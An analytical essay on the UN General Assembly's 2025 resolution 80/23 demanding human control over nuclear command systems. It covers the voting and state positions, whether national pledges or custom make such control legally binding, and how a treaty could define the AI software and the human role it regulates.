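States without nuclear weapons sought a firmer commitment from the UN General Assembly. In June 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on using nuclear weapons, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). In October Mexico proposed a resolution on the subject, with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as its first co-sponsors. The Assembly adopted it on December 1, 2025 as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025).

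The preamble gives two main reasons for concern. AI could reduce human control and leave less time to act, especially when a government is deciding whether to launch. AI systems can also malfunction, hallucinate or be hacked, and their errors could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. The Assembly takes note of the Biden–Xi statement and the 2022 wording. It credits the 2022 wording only to France and Britain, although the United States helped write it.

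In paragraph 1 the Assembly "demands" that human control and oversight "is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems until nuclear disarmament is complete. The demand covers entire systems, whether or not they contain AI, so it goes much further than what Biden and Xi affirmed. The sentence does not specify who must maintain the control.

In paragraph 2 the Assembly "urges" nuclear-weapon states to adopt and publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, if they have not already done so. The policies should also affirm that NC3 systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Governments are to report to relevant forums on how they implement this, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". Only the P5 count as nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so the other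 four nuclear-armed governments could argue that the paragraph is not addressed to them.

In paragraph 3 the Assembly "stresses" the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, such as exchanges of information, to keep humans in control. In paragraph 4 it puts the subject on the agenda of its next session.

The resolution does not define human control or provide a way to check it. It also does not ban AI from NC3. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, made this point while urging every state to vote for the resolution.

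The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

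Some states also insisted on separate votes on two paragraphs, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The preamble's paragraph on the technical weaknesses of AI passed by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions. Paragraph 4 only places an item on an agenda, but eight states voted against it and 44 abstained.

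### Why the nuclear-armed states would not support it

France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, explained their opposition to the draft resolution on human control while it was still in the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the Assembly. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three governments objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In the next sentence they repeated their own commitment to human control, in the wording of 2022.

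Their objection has some basis. The preamble mentions benefits of AI for verifying disarmament but none for early warning or communications. Other states had the same complaint but did not vote against the resolution. Switzerland said the text could have better highlighted how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the unofficial transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), but it voted in favour. Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and abstained.

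Bruun and colleagues note that Britain and France co-sponsored a second resolution, on military AI in general, so the two countries do not seem to mind the Assembly discussing military AI as long as the subject isn't nuclear command. The United States voted against both resolutions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation said the general resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI. Given that objection, better wording about benefits would probably not have won an American vote for the nuclear resolution.

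The other explanations are available mainly through Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia thought the Assembly should not take up the subject until the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Those states are not discussing how to put the principle into practice, so waiting for them could postpone the matter indefinitely. China's reasons for abstaining resembled those of the Western powers. Pakistan thought the text was too narrow because it dealt only with NC3, and complained that it ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states run these systems and how much they disclose. Reaching Critical Will does not list Israel or North Korea among the states that explained their votes.

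Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the opponents wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from India's Observer Research Foundation, similarly concludes that they were avoiding future commitments that might constrain them. No government gave this reason, but it is consistent with the votes. Mexico had already softened the draft to attract wider support. Egypt voted for the softened text but regretted how much of the original ambition had gone, and said the nuclear-weapon states had still chosen to "turn their back".

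The Assembly's next session opened in September 2026 with the subject on its provisional agenda. It is unclear whether anything has resulted. Paragraph 4 contained no request for a report, a meeting or a group of experts, so a debate alone would satisfy it.

### Can a government bind itself by making a promise?

The pledges might already legally bind the states that made them, even without a treaty. The main authority for this is a pair of cases that Australia and New Zealand brought against France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to appear before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), but while the cases were pending, its President and ministers publicly stated several times that the 1974 tests would be the last in the atmosphere. In December 1974, the Court ruled that these statements legally bound France to stop. It held that a public declaration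 can create an obligation if the state intends to be bound, even if no one accepts the declaration or offers anything in return. It added that judges should interpret such declarations narrowly when they limit a state's freedom of action.

New Zealand saw the effect a restrictive interpretation could have in 1995, when France announced a new series of underground tests. New Zealand asked the Court to reopen its case, but the Court refused because the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

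In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew on these and later cases to write ten guiding principles. To bind a state, a declaration must be public, show a will to be bound, and be clear and specific. It must also come from someone with authority to bind the state, which heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have automatically. Its legal effect depends on its content, the circumstances and how other states reacted.

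The Biden–Xi statement easily meets the tests of publicity and authority. But affirming a *need* for something only expresses an opinion about what ought to happen, and neither president said his government would do it. The evidence that the statement is a treaty between the two countries is also much weaker than in a case the ICJ decided in 1994. The court found that signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were an international agreement, because they listed commitments the ministers had accepted. Biden and Xi signed no such minutes, and their statement is one sentence about a shared view in official summaries of a long conversation.

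China's white paper, like the 2024 statement, describes what is essential without a commitment to do it. Russia's report describes how Russia runs its forces but contains no promise about the future. Pakistan only supports a principle. India's "will remain" sounds more like a promise, but it came from the Foreign Secretary, who is India's most senior diplomat, not its foreign minister, so India could dispute his authority to bind the state. That objection may fail, because other officials can bind a state within their own field if they have been given the power.

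Britain's June 2022 wording is firmer because "we will ensure" is a promise and "at all times" leaves little room for exceptions. But it appeared in a national defence strategy, a kind of document that governments rewrite regularly and use mostly to tell their own forces and suppliers what they plan to do.

The best candidate for a binding promise is probably the joint commitment that three governments made publicly to the members of a treaty in August 2022. They repeated it at the UN in October 2025, when the United States had a different president, and called it a "long-standing commitment". A lawyer for a non-nuclear state could argue that governments keep repeating a promise like this to the rest of the world only if they expect other states to rely on it.

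A 1986 case makes this argument hard to win. Mali's president had told a journalist that his country would accept the findings of a mediation commission on its border with Burkina Faso. A chamber of the ICJ held that the remark did not bind Mali. The chamber called for particular caution with declarations not directed at any specific recipient, and noted that the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted an obligation. France in 1974 could hardly have signed an agreement with Australia without seeming to concede that its tests were unlawful. Britain, France and the United States face no comparable obstacle to signing a treaty on human control, but have chosen not to sign one.

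Even winning a case might achieve little. A court reading the 2022 commitment restrictively would have to decide which actions are "critical", a word the three governments left undefined. It could be fairly confident that letting a computer order a launch by itself would break the promise, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether using a program to filter warnings before an officer sees them would also break it. The three governments could also try to withdraw the promise. The Commission's principles forbid them to do so arbitrarily, but whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends partly on how far others have relied on the promise. No government has publicly changed its nuclear forces or plans in reliance on this one.

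### Has human control become custom?

If states generally followed a practice and accepted it as law, the resulting customary rule would bind all nine nuclear-armed states, including Israel and North Korea. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the ICJ said that such practice should be "extensive and virtually uniform" and should include the practice of states "whose interests are specially affected".

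State practice supports only a narrow customary rule that a person must give the order to launch nuclear weapons. No state is known to let a machine give that order. By most accounts, even the Soviet Perimeter system, designed to launch a retaliatory strike if the leadership was dead, left the last step to officers in a bunker. Governments keep their use of software in earlier stages mostly secret, so it can't do much to create a rule for those stages. The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on identifying custom explain that practice must be known to other states to count.

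Acceptance as law is harder to show. The ICJ's predecessor considered a similar problem in the *Lotus* case of 1927, after a French ship collided with a Turkish one and Turkey prosecuted the French officer. France pointed out that states had usually refrained from such prosecutions. The court replied that this would show a custom only if those states had refrained because they felt a duty to. Governments have obvious reasons of their own to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, since a president is unlikely to want to hand this power to a program or to anyone else. Keeping humans in charge therefore does not by itself show that governments feel legally bound to do so.

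Nothing in the pledges suggests a sense of legal duty either. The governments describe human control as a policy, a need, a principle or a commitment, and Congress has called it "the policy of the United States", but none of them says that international law requires it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ had a longer record to consider, since no state had used them in war since 1945. The Court still would not infer a customary ban, because states were deeply divided over whether their restraint expressed a legal rule and several still relied on deterrence.

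Lawyers disagree about how much weight the nuclear-armed states should have here. Their governments regard themselves as specially affected by any rule on nuclear weapons. Judge Shahabuddeen rejected this in his dissent from the 1996 opinion, arguing that when a weapon could destroy every state, all states are equally affected, because what matters is the consequences of using it and not who owns it. His argument is persuasive for a rule on whether anyone may use nuclear weapons, but less so for a rule on how to run an NC3 system, since only nine states run one and the others have no practice of their own to contribute. Those other states can still express a view about the law, and the 75 parties to the nuclear ban treaty had a chance to do so on December 4, 2026. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that they called on all nuclear-armed countries to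 keep their weapons under human control. The nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference.

The nine nuclear-armed states seem to keep humans in control of at least the launch order, but they have never accepted this as a rule. A customary-law ban on nuclear weapons faces partly the opposite problem, because many states believe in the ban but the nine do not follow it.

That could change more easily than the law on the weapons themselves. A state can escape a new customary rule if it objects clearly and persistently while the rule is forming. In their October 2025 statement, Britain, France and the United States denied that the nuclear ban treaty contributed to customary law in any way. They made no such denial about human control, and reaffirmed their commitment to it. If one of them described that commitment as a legal duty and the others did not object, the case for a narrow customary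 rule would be much stronger.

### The resolution as evidence of law

The word "demands" does not make resolution 80/23 binding, but a resolution can still be evidence that a customary rule exists or is emerging. In 1996 the ICJ said that whether a resolution provides such evidence depends on its content and the conditions in which the Assembly adopted it. The Court then examined decades of resolutions calling nuclear use illegal. Many states had voted against several of them or abstained, and the Court concluded that the resolutions did not establish a legal rule.

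Resolution 80/23 is weaker than those earlier texts in one respect, because the Assembly does not call a lack of human control illegal. It cites no legal rule requiring such control, and the preamble relies on risks and earlier political statements. In paragraph 3, the Assembly calls on states to *develop* common understandings on keeping humans in control, which suggests that they do not have them yet and makes the resolution even harder to use in court. Switzerland, a supporter, complained that the text did not consider what is specific about ensuring human control in the nuclear field.

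The vote does not establish a binding rule either. The 118 states in favour make up about three-fifths of the UN's 193 members, and none of them has a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system for nuclear weapons of its own. Three of the opponents reaffirmed human control when explaining their votes, so a lawyer could argue that they did not reject the principle. But that argument still depends on the wording of the 2022 commitment, which the three governments have never described as law.

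The Assembly has helped produce binding law on a nuclear subject before, when the nuclear powers wanted it to. In 1963 it unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space, after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the text. The declaration said only that states "should be guided by" the principles, which is milder than "demands". Four years later, the Outer Space Treaty included most of the principles and banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

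## Why legal writing on the subject has stayed at the level of principle

The negotiators of the Outer Space Treaty worked from drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted in June 1966. No government appears to have published a draft treaty on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Legal scholars sometimes write model treaties when governments will not, but critics say that on this subject most of them argue for rules without drafting any. That criticism seems fair for AI, but it is much less fair for nuclear weapons law in general.

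### What five works supply

The five works below date from 2021 to 2026 and include peer-reviewed articles. They are examples rather than a systematic review, and a different five might give a somewhat different picture. This section assesses each work by how many of the five parts of a workable instrument it supplies: object, duty, parties, check and consequence.

*Nuclear Weapons Law* (2021), by Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, is the clearest counter-example to the complaint that legal writing has stayed at the level of principle. It sets out a series of numbered rules with a commentary on each. Boothby is a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, and Heintschel von Heinegg is a German professor of international law. Their enlarged version, *The law on nuclear weapons* (2025), draws on a panel of 15 experts and has 76 rules, according to the bookseller Schweitzer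 Online.

The last chapter of the 2021 book *Implications of International Law for Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* turns the rules into instructions for the people who run these systems. It says a state's NC3 documents should explain how planners select and verify targets, how technicians program the coordinates into a missile, and whether a controller can divert and disable the warhead until it detonates. Under its recommendations, a submarine commander who receives a launch order from a leader known to be unstable has to verify that the order is lawful, and should refuse it if he cannot. The chapter also warns that a "legal annex" is of little value if the operating procedures ignore it. Much of this is advice and not existing law, but it is much more specific than the principle that "humans must decide".

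The chapter does not discuss AI, though, and the book's index has no entry for AI or autonomous weapons. The closest it comes is a recommendation that, before sending an unmanned vessel on patrol with nuclear weapons, a state should announce whether it regards the vessel as a warship.

Crawford, whose article first appeared in the *Journal for Peace and Nuclear Disarmament*, also drafts rules, 15 of them, but for a voluntary code.

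The other three works concentrate on AI. *Taming the Terminator* (Chang, 2025), a law review article, recommends combining targeted bans, non-binding technical standards and domestic regulation for military AI. Chang would first address high-risk uses such as autonomous control of nuclear weapons. The article covers this model in about three pages, which leaves little room for drafting legal text.

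*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a collection of 13 research articles on AI and decisions to go to war. Erskine and Miller want regulation to cover the software that shapes how leaders perceive threats, which is a better target than most. But they leave open how to regulate it, on what principles, and whether the rules should bind technology companies as well as states.

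*Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Warfare and Towards Laws* (Ahmed, 2025), a preprint by a professor of journalism in Bangladesh, calls for binding rules and for AI clauses in arms control agreements. Ahmed also aims to propose oversight bodies and verification mechanisms. He asks, "Can a treaty regulate an evolving software model?" Anyone drafting one of those clauses would have to answer that question first.

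| Work | Object | Duty | Parties | Check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg | Nuclear operations and NC3, without AI | Dozens of detailed rules | All states | Each state's own legal review | State responsibility and criminal law |
| Crawford | NC3 | 15 voluntary rules | Nuclear-armed and other states | Voluntary at most | None in law |
| Chang | Autonomous control of nuclear weapons, as an example | A targeted ban | States in general | Non-binding testing standards | Domestic regulation |
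| Erskine and Miller | AI that informs or makes decisions to go to war | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Ahmed | AI in nuclear command and decision-making | Binding clauses, as an aim | States in general | Verification, as an aim | Responsibility, as a research question |

The two works with detailed rules cover nuclear operations as a whole, while the three on AI mostly identify what needs a rule. Five works are too few to prove that the whole literature divides this way, but there are several reasons to expect that it does.

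### Secrecy

A lawyer who wants to regulate the software in NC3 has to know roughly what it does, and governments keep nearly all of that secret. Crawford could establish that some states leave the launch decision to one person and others require at least two senior officials to agree. Beyond such basics, she found little uniformity in how states set up or run these systems, so lawyers have no common practice to write down as a rule.

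Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg face the same difficulty. They advise each state to decide in peacetime which nuclear incidents it would treat as an armed attack, and to record the answer in "probably classified" doctrine. This advice is realistic, but it puts the definitions a treaty drafter would most like to see into documents that only one government can read. In the same chapter, they write that states have a mutual interest in being confident about each other's NC3, but secret doctrine can do little to build that confidence.

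Secrecy only partly explains why legal writing has stayed at the level of principle. States were also hiding their cyber operations in 2013, when a group of international lawyers published the *Tallinn Manual*, with 95 rules on cyber warfare. Much like Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, the group applied general rules on force and the protection of civilians, which hold whatever equipment a state uses. Lawyers could already do the same for AI in NC3.

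Writing a new rule for the software is harder. Suppose a lawyer wants to bar a data-fusion program from reporting a probable attack unless two independent kinds of sensor agree. She would need to know whether any current program does this, how often the sensors disagree, and how many minutes the extra check would take. Without those facts, she will probably fall back on a phrase like "appropriate human oversight", which is too general to be wrong about any particular system.

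### Borrowed words

Much of the vocabulary comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Chang, for example, uses the American military's division of systems into those with a human in, on or out of the loop, and defines AI weapons as systems that can "select and engage targets" with limited human intervention. These terms fit a drone reasonably well, but an early-warning program does not select or engage targets. A drafter who starts from them will therefore tend to write a rule that covers the launch but not the warning that led to it.

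Erskine and Miller call this a "regulatory blind spot". They say that governments have rarely discussed limits on AI in decisions to go to war, because most of the diplomacy concerns weapons on the battlefield. Their examples include the UN expert group on autonomous weapons and the American-led Political Declaration on military AI, which 51 countries had signed by November 2023. They read the declaration as a text about weapon systems and the law on the conduct of war. The declaration's history supports their reading, since the November 2023 version omitted a clause on human control over nuclear weapons that was in the version Washington published that February.

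They give several reasons why decision-support software has received little attention. It does not look like part of the "kill chain", and much of it has civilian uses. The deliberations it would serve are secret, and governments dislike outside limits on how they decide to go to war. Some of the danger is also still speculative, so it is easy to overlook.

The division of work between institutions makes this worse. The talks in Geneva produced most of the legal work on autonomy, but their parent convention covers only conventional weapons. Nuclear arms control has its own specialists, who are used to hardware that inspectors can count. According to Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*, Cold War agreements on strategic stability generally concerned specific types of nuclear weapon and their delivery systems. A program that ranks warnings is therefore outside the usual work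 of both groups of lawyers.

This may be changing. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked for views on military AI in "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", and the Secretary-General published a report on the replies in June 2025. Erskine and Miller consider this shift promising but still at an early stage.

### Fewer treaties

Lawyers also have less reason to draft arms control treaties than they did in the 1970s or 1990s, because the United States and Russia have been leaving the ones they had. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. In 2023 Russia left the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty. New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House, a research centre at the University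 of Pennsylvania, attributes this largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American worries about China's nuclear buildup.

Perry World House doubts that the old model can be adapted at all. Two superpowers could negotiate rough equality, but a balance that three will accept is much harder to find. Domestic politics could also stop a treaty from being negotiated or carried out. Lawfare adds that new technologies emerge too quickly for the working groups of diplomats and technologists meant to keep the agreements up to date.

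States still make treaties, including treaties on AI. In 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature a binding convention on AI, human rights and democracy. The governments were willing to accept legal duties on AI as long as those duties did not cover national defence, which Article 3 excludes from the convention's scope.

Crawford proposes a non-binding code because states have become reluctant to make formal law on security, an NC3 treaty seems remote, and such codes have worked before. This is sensible if the aim is to get governments to adopt something soon, but it is a weaker reason for scholars not to draft a treaty, since they can write a model treaty without a willing government. In 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists and disarmament specialists wrote a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention without waiting for the nuclear-armed states to agree, and the UN circulated it at Costa Rica's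 request. It defined its terms and provided for an inspection agency and a procedure for disputes. China, India and Pakistan regularly voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on such a convention, but the United States and Russia did not.

### The fear of making nuclear weapons respectable

That model was drafted to abolish nuclear weapons. Many of the lawyers with the strongest motive to draft nuclear treaties also want abolition, and some of them may object to regulating how states use the weapons. A clause that forbids a launch unless a human authorises it could be read as permitting the launch when a human does. Anyone who believes that every nuclear strike is illegal would be conceding that point in exchange for a lesser restriction.

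That belief is a serious legal position. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg do not adopt it, but in *Where Would We Be with Nuclear Weapons Without International Law?* (2025) they write that prohibitionist states argue for it "persuasively". Its effect on the literature is hard to judge because authors who decide not to draft a clause seldom publish their reasons.

The record of disarmament advocates suggests that the effect is limited. Reaching Critical Will campaigned for resolution 80/23, and the parties to the nuclear ban treaty called for human control in December 2026. The resolution demands human control only until nuclear disarmament is complete, which makes it easier for abolitionists to support. Lawyers from states that consider the weapons inherently unlawful also sat on the panel for the 2025 commentary and agreed to its publication, as its editors recount in the Lieber Institute's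 *Is Nuclear Weapons Law Stopping the Nukes?* (2025). But they were stating existing law, and helping to write a new procedure for launching nuclear weapons would be a bigger step.

A fairly simple clause can also answer the objection. In 1949 governments worried that humanitarian rules for civil wars would give rebels a kind of recognition, so the negotiators of the Geneva Conventions added a sentence to Article 3 saying that applying the rules would not affect the parties' legal status. A treaty on AI in NC3 could likewise say that it does not affect any party's position on whether nuclear weapons are lawful. This wouldn't satisfy every abolitionist, but it would keep a court from treating the treaty as permission.

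### Why states wait

Even governments that like the idea of a rule may want to put it off. *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019), by the political scientist Justin Key Canfil, argues that states delay because they cannot see how far their rivals have got with a technology, even though they could often foresee the harm.

Suppose country A is ahead of country B in some military technology, and each keeps its work secret so that the other cannot copy it. A ban would take away A's valuable lead if B is years behind, but it might save both countries an expensive race if B is about to catch up. A cannot tell how close B is, so it keeps developing the technology. By the time it learns that B was close behind, both have the technology or are about to deploy it, and a ban would mean giving up something they already have.

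Early control therefore appeals only to an unusually farsighted leading state that already suspects its advantage will be short. Canfil formalises this in a model of how states learn about each other, and tests it on data on anticipatory agreements since 1850 and on two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems. States eventually restricted both in treaties of the 1970s, so states can escape the trap. Perry World House cites a 2026 article by Canfil, *The Opacity Trap*, for the related point that states want to stay flexible while they are still adopting a technology.

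The theory fits AI in early warning rather well. The United States and China both hide what they are building, each could hope to gain an advantage from faster and clearer warnings, and neither can easily tell whether the other is ahead.

Fear of giving up a lead does not explain well why no binding rule covers the use of AI in the launch decision. Erskine and Miller find very little inclination anywhere to hand that decision to AI, and Perry World House notes that governments have disavowed the idea fairly easily, though without formal commitments. A state gives up no lead by banning something it does not want. The nine nuclear-armed governments probably have no such rule because they dislike any legal limit on nuclear command, or because they see no need for a treaty against something nobody is doing.

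Some analysts think speed is the bigger obstacle. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. Perry World House argues, in effect, that this pace matters less than how quickly armed forces can adopt what the laboratories make, which it says takes years rather than months. The second view seems more convincing for NC3, because the American system still mixes Cold War equipment with modern technology. Perry World House also sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins. The standards and tests for AI are partly public, so a treaty could refer to them without anyone revealing a classified program.

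### Can principles come first?

Scholars who stay with principles can reasonably argue that law often starts this way. Sweden and Switzerland raised the problem of blinding laser weapons in 1986, and in 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol banning them. A group of charities launched the campaign against landmines in 1992, and governments signed the Ottawa Convention five years later. Governments began making pledges about AI and nuclear weapons only in 2022, so the lack of a treaty is not yet unusual.

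General wording can also outlast precise wording. Canfil's later article *Convergent Flexibility* examines when new technology disrupts existing law, and one of its cases is novichok, a group of nerve agents. Russian operatives used novichok in Salisbury in 2018, when the Chemical Weapons Convention did not yet list it. Novichok was illegal anyway because the convention defines a chemical weapon partly by its purpose, and the parties added it to the list in 2019. A treaty that named today's machine-learning methods would probably become outdated sooner than one that named a function, such as deciding whether an alarm is real.

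The Chemical Weapons Convention also shows how little a principle does alone. It supplements its broad definition with lists of chemicals, inspectors and a procedure for changing the lists.

The campaigns on lasers and landmines also went beyond stating principles. Between 1989 and 1991 the Red Cross held meetings of experts, including eye specialists and military officers, to establish what lasers do to the eye and how armies might use them. The protocol could then be fairly exact in banning laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision. On landmines, Austria's 1996 draft treaty became the basis for the negotiations. The final text includes a definition, deadlines for destroying stocks, annual reports, fact-finding missions and a duty to punish violations under national law.

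A treaty on AI in NC3 would achieve almost nothing without at least some of the nine states that have such systems, and better drafting would not change that. By contrast, the Ottawa Convention did a great deal of good without China, Russia or the United States, because every country that stops laying mines makes some fields safer. The laser protocol is the better precedent because all of the P5 joined it, but they were giving up a weapon of marginal military value. Agreements of this kind can also lose members when the threat changes. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the Ottawa Convention since Russia invaded Ukraine.

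The defence justifies the early work, which gave governments a phrase they could agree on, but it is less persuasive for an article written in 2026. The landmine campaigners had to convince armies that a weapon they used every day was unacceptable, and they did it by arguing about principle. But seven of the nine nuclear-armed governments have already endorsed human control in some form, so another article urging it has few governments left to persuade.

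## Defining what is regulated and what the duty is

The drafters of a treaty on AI in nuclear command have to decide what it covers before they set out the parties' duties. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) describes the task as turning "a broad political principle into operational safeguards". Each way of defining what the treaty covers leaves out some dangerous software, and most also restrict something harmless.

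### Technology, function or decision

A treaty that regulated the technology itself, by banning AI from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), would also ban harmless and useful software. Machine learning is only another way of programming a computer, as Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, so it can appear anywhere in the system that a computer does. His example is the word processor. Staff in nuclear headquarters almost certainly write reports with software that completes their words, which nobody minds but a literal ban would prohibit. The ban would also stop software that predicts when a missile part is about to fail. Some uses of AI might even make war less likely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* suggests that AI could give leaders more time by processing large volumes of satellite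 and radar data.

A drafter could narrow the ban to machine learning. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, wants a firm line between rule-based programs and the newer kinds because their risks differ. A rule-based program works well on inputs its programmers expected and badly on the rest. A deep-learning model, the kind behind chatbots, can also report with high confidence something that isn't there, such as an object in an empty image. Drawing the line here would exempt the Cold War software that nuclear-armed states already run, which should make the treaty easier to sign, but it would also exempt the most alarming nuclear automation that any state is known to have built.

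The Soviet Union brought that system, Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand in the West, into service around 1985. It was meant to fire the country's missiles if an American strike had killed everyone entitled to give the order. Greene (2023) describes the sequence in *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided*. A human first switched the system on, and a network of sensors then looked for signs of a nuclear attack. If it found them, the system tried to reach the leadership, and if nobody answered, the choice passed to a designated official. Blair (1993) recounts that American intelligence watched an exercise on November 13, 1984, in which two long-range missiles flew 40 minutes apart.

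Accounts differ on how much that last official mattered. Blair wrote that Perimeter could launch thousands of warheads "automatically" once the top commanders were dead. In ABC News's *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, the historian David Hoffman called the officers in the bunker a "human firewall" with criteria to apply. He added that some people expect soldiers drilled to follow orders would have launched without hesitation, while others think the officers would have stopped to think.

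Perimeter is a good test of any definition. As far as outsiders know, it ran on fixed rules, so a ban on machine learning would not cover it. Greene cites Perimeter as a warning and proposes banning semi-autonomous and fully autonomous "AI-enabled" nuclear weapons, but his ban would cover it only if fixed rules count as AI. A rule on the launch decision alone might also fail to cover it, because Moscow could say that a human decided, either when someone switched the system on or when an officer in the bunker acted.

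It isn't obvious that a treaty should ban Perimeter. Hoffman thinks it was meant to relieve the pressure on ageing leaders. A leader who knows that retaliation will happen without him has less reason to fire at the first warning, which may be false.

The launch decision is the narrowest thing a law could regulate and the easiest to agree on, because no government is known to want to automate it. For the same reason, protecting it from automation achieves less than it seems to. An article in War on the Rocks argues that preventing AI from taking independent control of nuclear weapons "does little to reduce the real risks" of an unintended launch. Shanahan (2026), the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, similarly thinks the most consequential risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe to be true (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating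 the Risks of AI Integration*).

A drafter could instead list functions: judging whether an attack is under way, choosing targets, ranking the options a president sees, and sending the launch order. The rule would then apply to any software that performs one of them, however its makers built it. The table shows which of six examples each kind of rule would cover.

| Software | All AI in NC3 | Machine learning in NC3 | Listed functions | Launch decision only |
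|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word completion in a headquarters report | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Plume recognition from the 1970s | If fixed rules count as AI | No | Yes | No |
| Perimeter | If fixed rules count as AI | No | Yes | Arguable |
| A trained program that fuses warning data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A trained program that ranks strike options | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intelligence software on a conventional network | No | No | If it performs a listed function | No |

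The last row matters because governments disagree on where NC3 ends. Su and colleagues found that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems. The American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision-making and directing forces. A clause about "NC3" could therefore apply more broadly to the United States than to China. The Pentagon also plans to connect its conventional command network to the nuclear one where it considers this appropriate, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024). A program on the conventional network could then influence a nuclear decision without being part of NC3. A list of functions deals with these problems better, provided the text covers those functions on any network.

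A treaty could also define the software it regulates by what happens when that software fails. Saltini argues that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences. Following that principle, a treaty could cover any software whose error could lead to a nuclear launch with no other system or person in place to catch it. This definition would not go out of date. But each government would have to judge which of its own programs met the test, and a government that trusted its officers to catch every error would conclude that the treaty covered none of its programs.

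A list of functions looks best on the merits, but Russia wrote in its reply to the UN on military AI that a definition should not rest on functions only. It also opposed putting existing highly automated systems into a special category for immediate restriction. Russia's June 2026 position paper (Russian Federation, 2026) nevertheless supports the case for a list of functions, because it calls AI technologies neutral and says talks should focus on their application. A drafter could try to accommodate both positions by listing functions, describing the types of system that perform them, and adding an annex of older systems that the parties may keep. The drawback is that the annex would probably include Perimeter, which Russia is thought to have kept.

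### Four phrases for human control

The pledges use several phrases for the human's role, and these phrases would require different things if they were law. Suppose a system like Lin's fully automated warning chain recommends a launch. The president has six minutes to decide, no other source of information, and full legal power to refuse, and he approves the launch.

The imaginary system had a human "in the loop", at least under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, which requires only that a person select and authorise. Lin notes that it is unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early warnings or recommending targets. According to the Arms Control Association, the phrase has historically referred to people who verified and analysed what the systems reported, dealt with technical problems as they arose, and made the launch decision. The imaginary system does not meet this older definition.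 A treaty that used the phrase without defining it would let each party choose between the two meanings.

Presidents Biden and Xi's wording, "control over the decision", is also satisfied, because the president could have refused. The phrase covers only the decision, so it would also allow software to send the order by itself.

In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the decision. The imaginary system probably fails this test, because assessing a warning directly informs the decision and no person did it. A government determined to keep the system could still argue that the assessment was not "critical", or that an officer who watched the screen was "involved".

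The fourth phrase, "positive human actions", comes from the US defence act for fiscal year 2025. According to the Arms Control Association, Congress made it national policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires such actions. The word "positive" is useful to a drafter because it means that somebody has to act and that silence does not count as consent. It therefore excludes an arrangement in which a missile launches unless an officer stops it. But the principle applies only after the President has decided, and everything that went wrong in the imaginary system happened before that. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, a project to develop specific safeguards, calls the principle necessary but insufficient.

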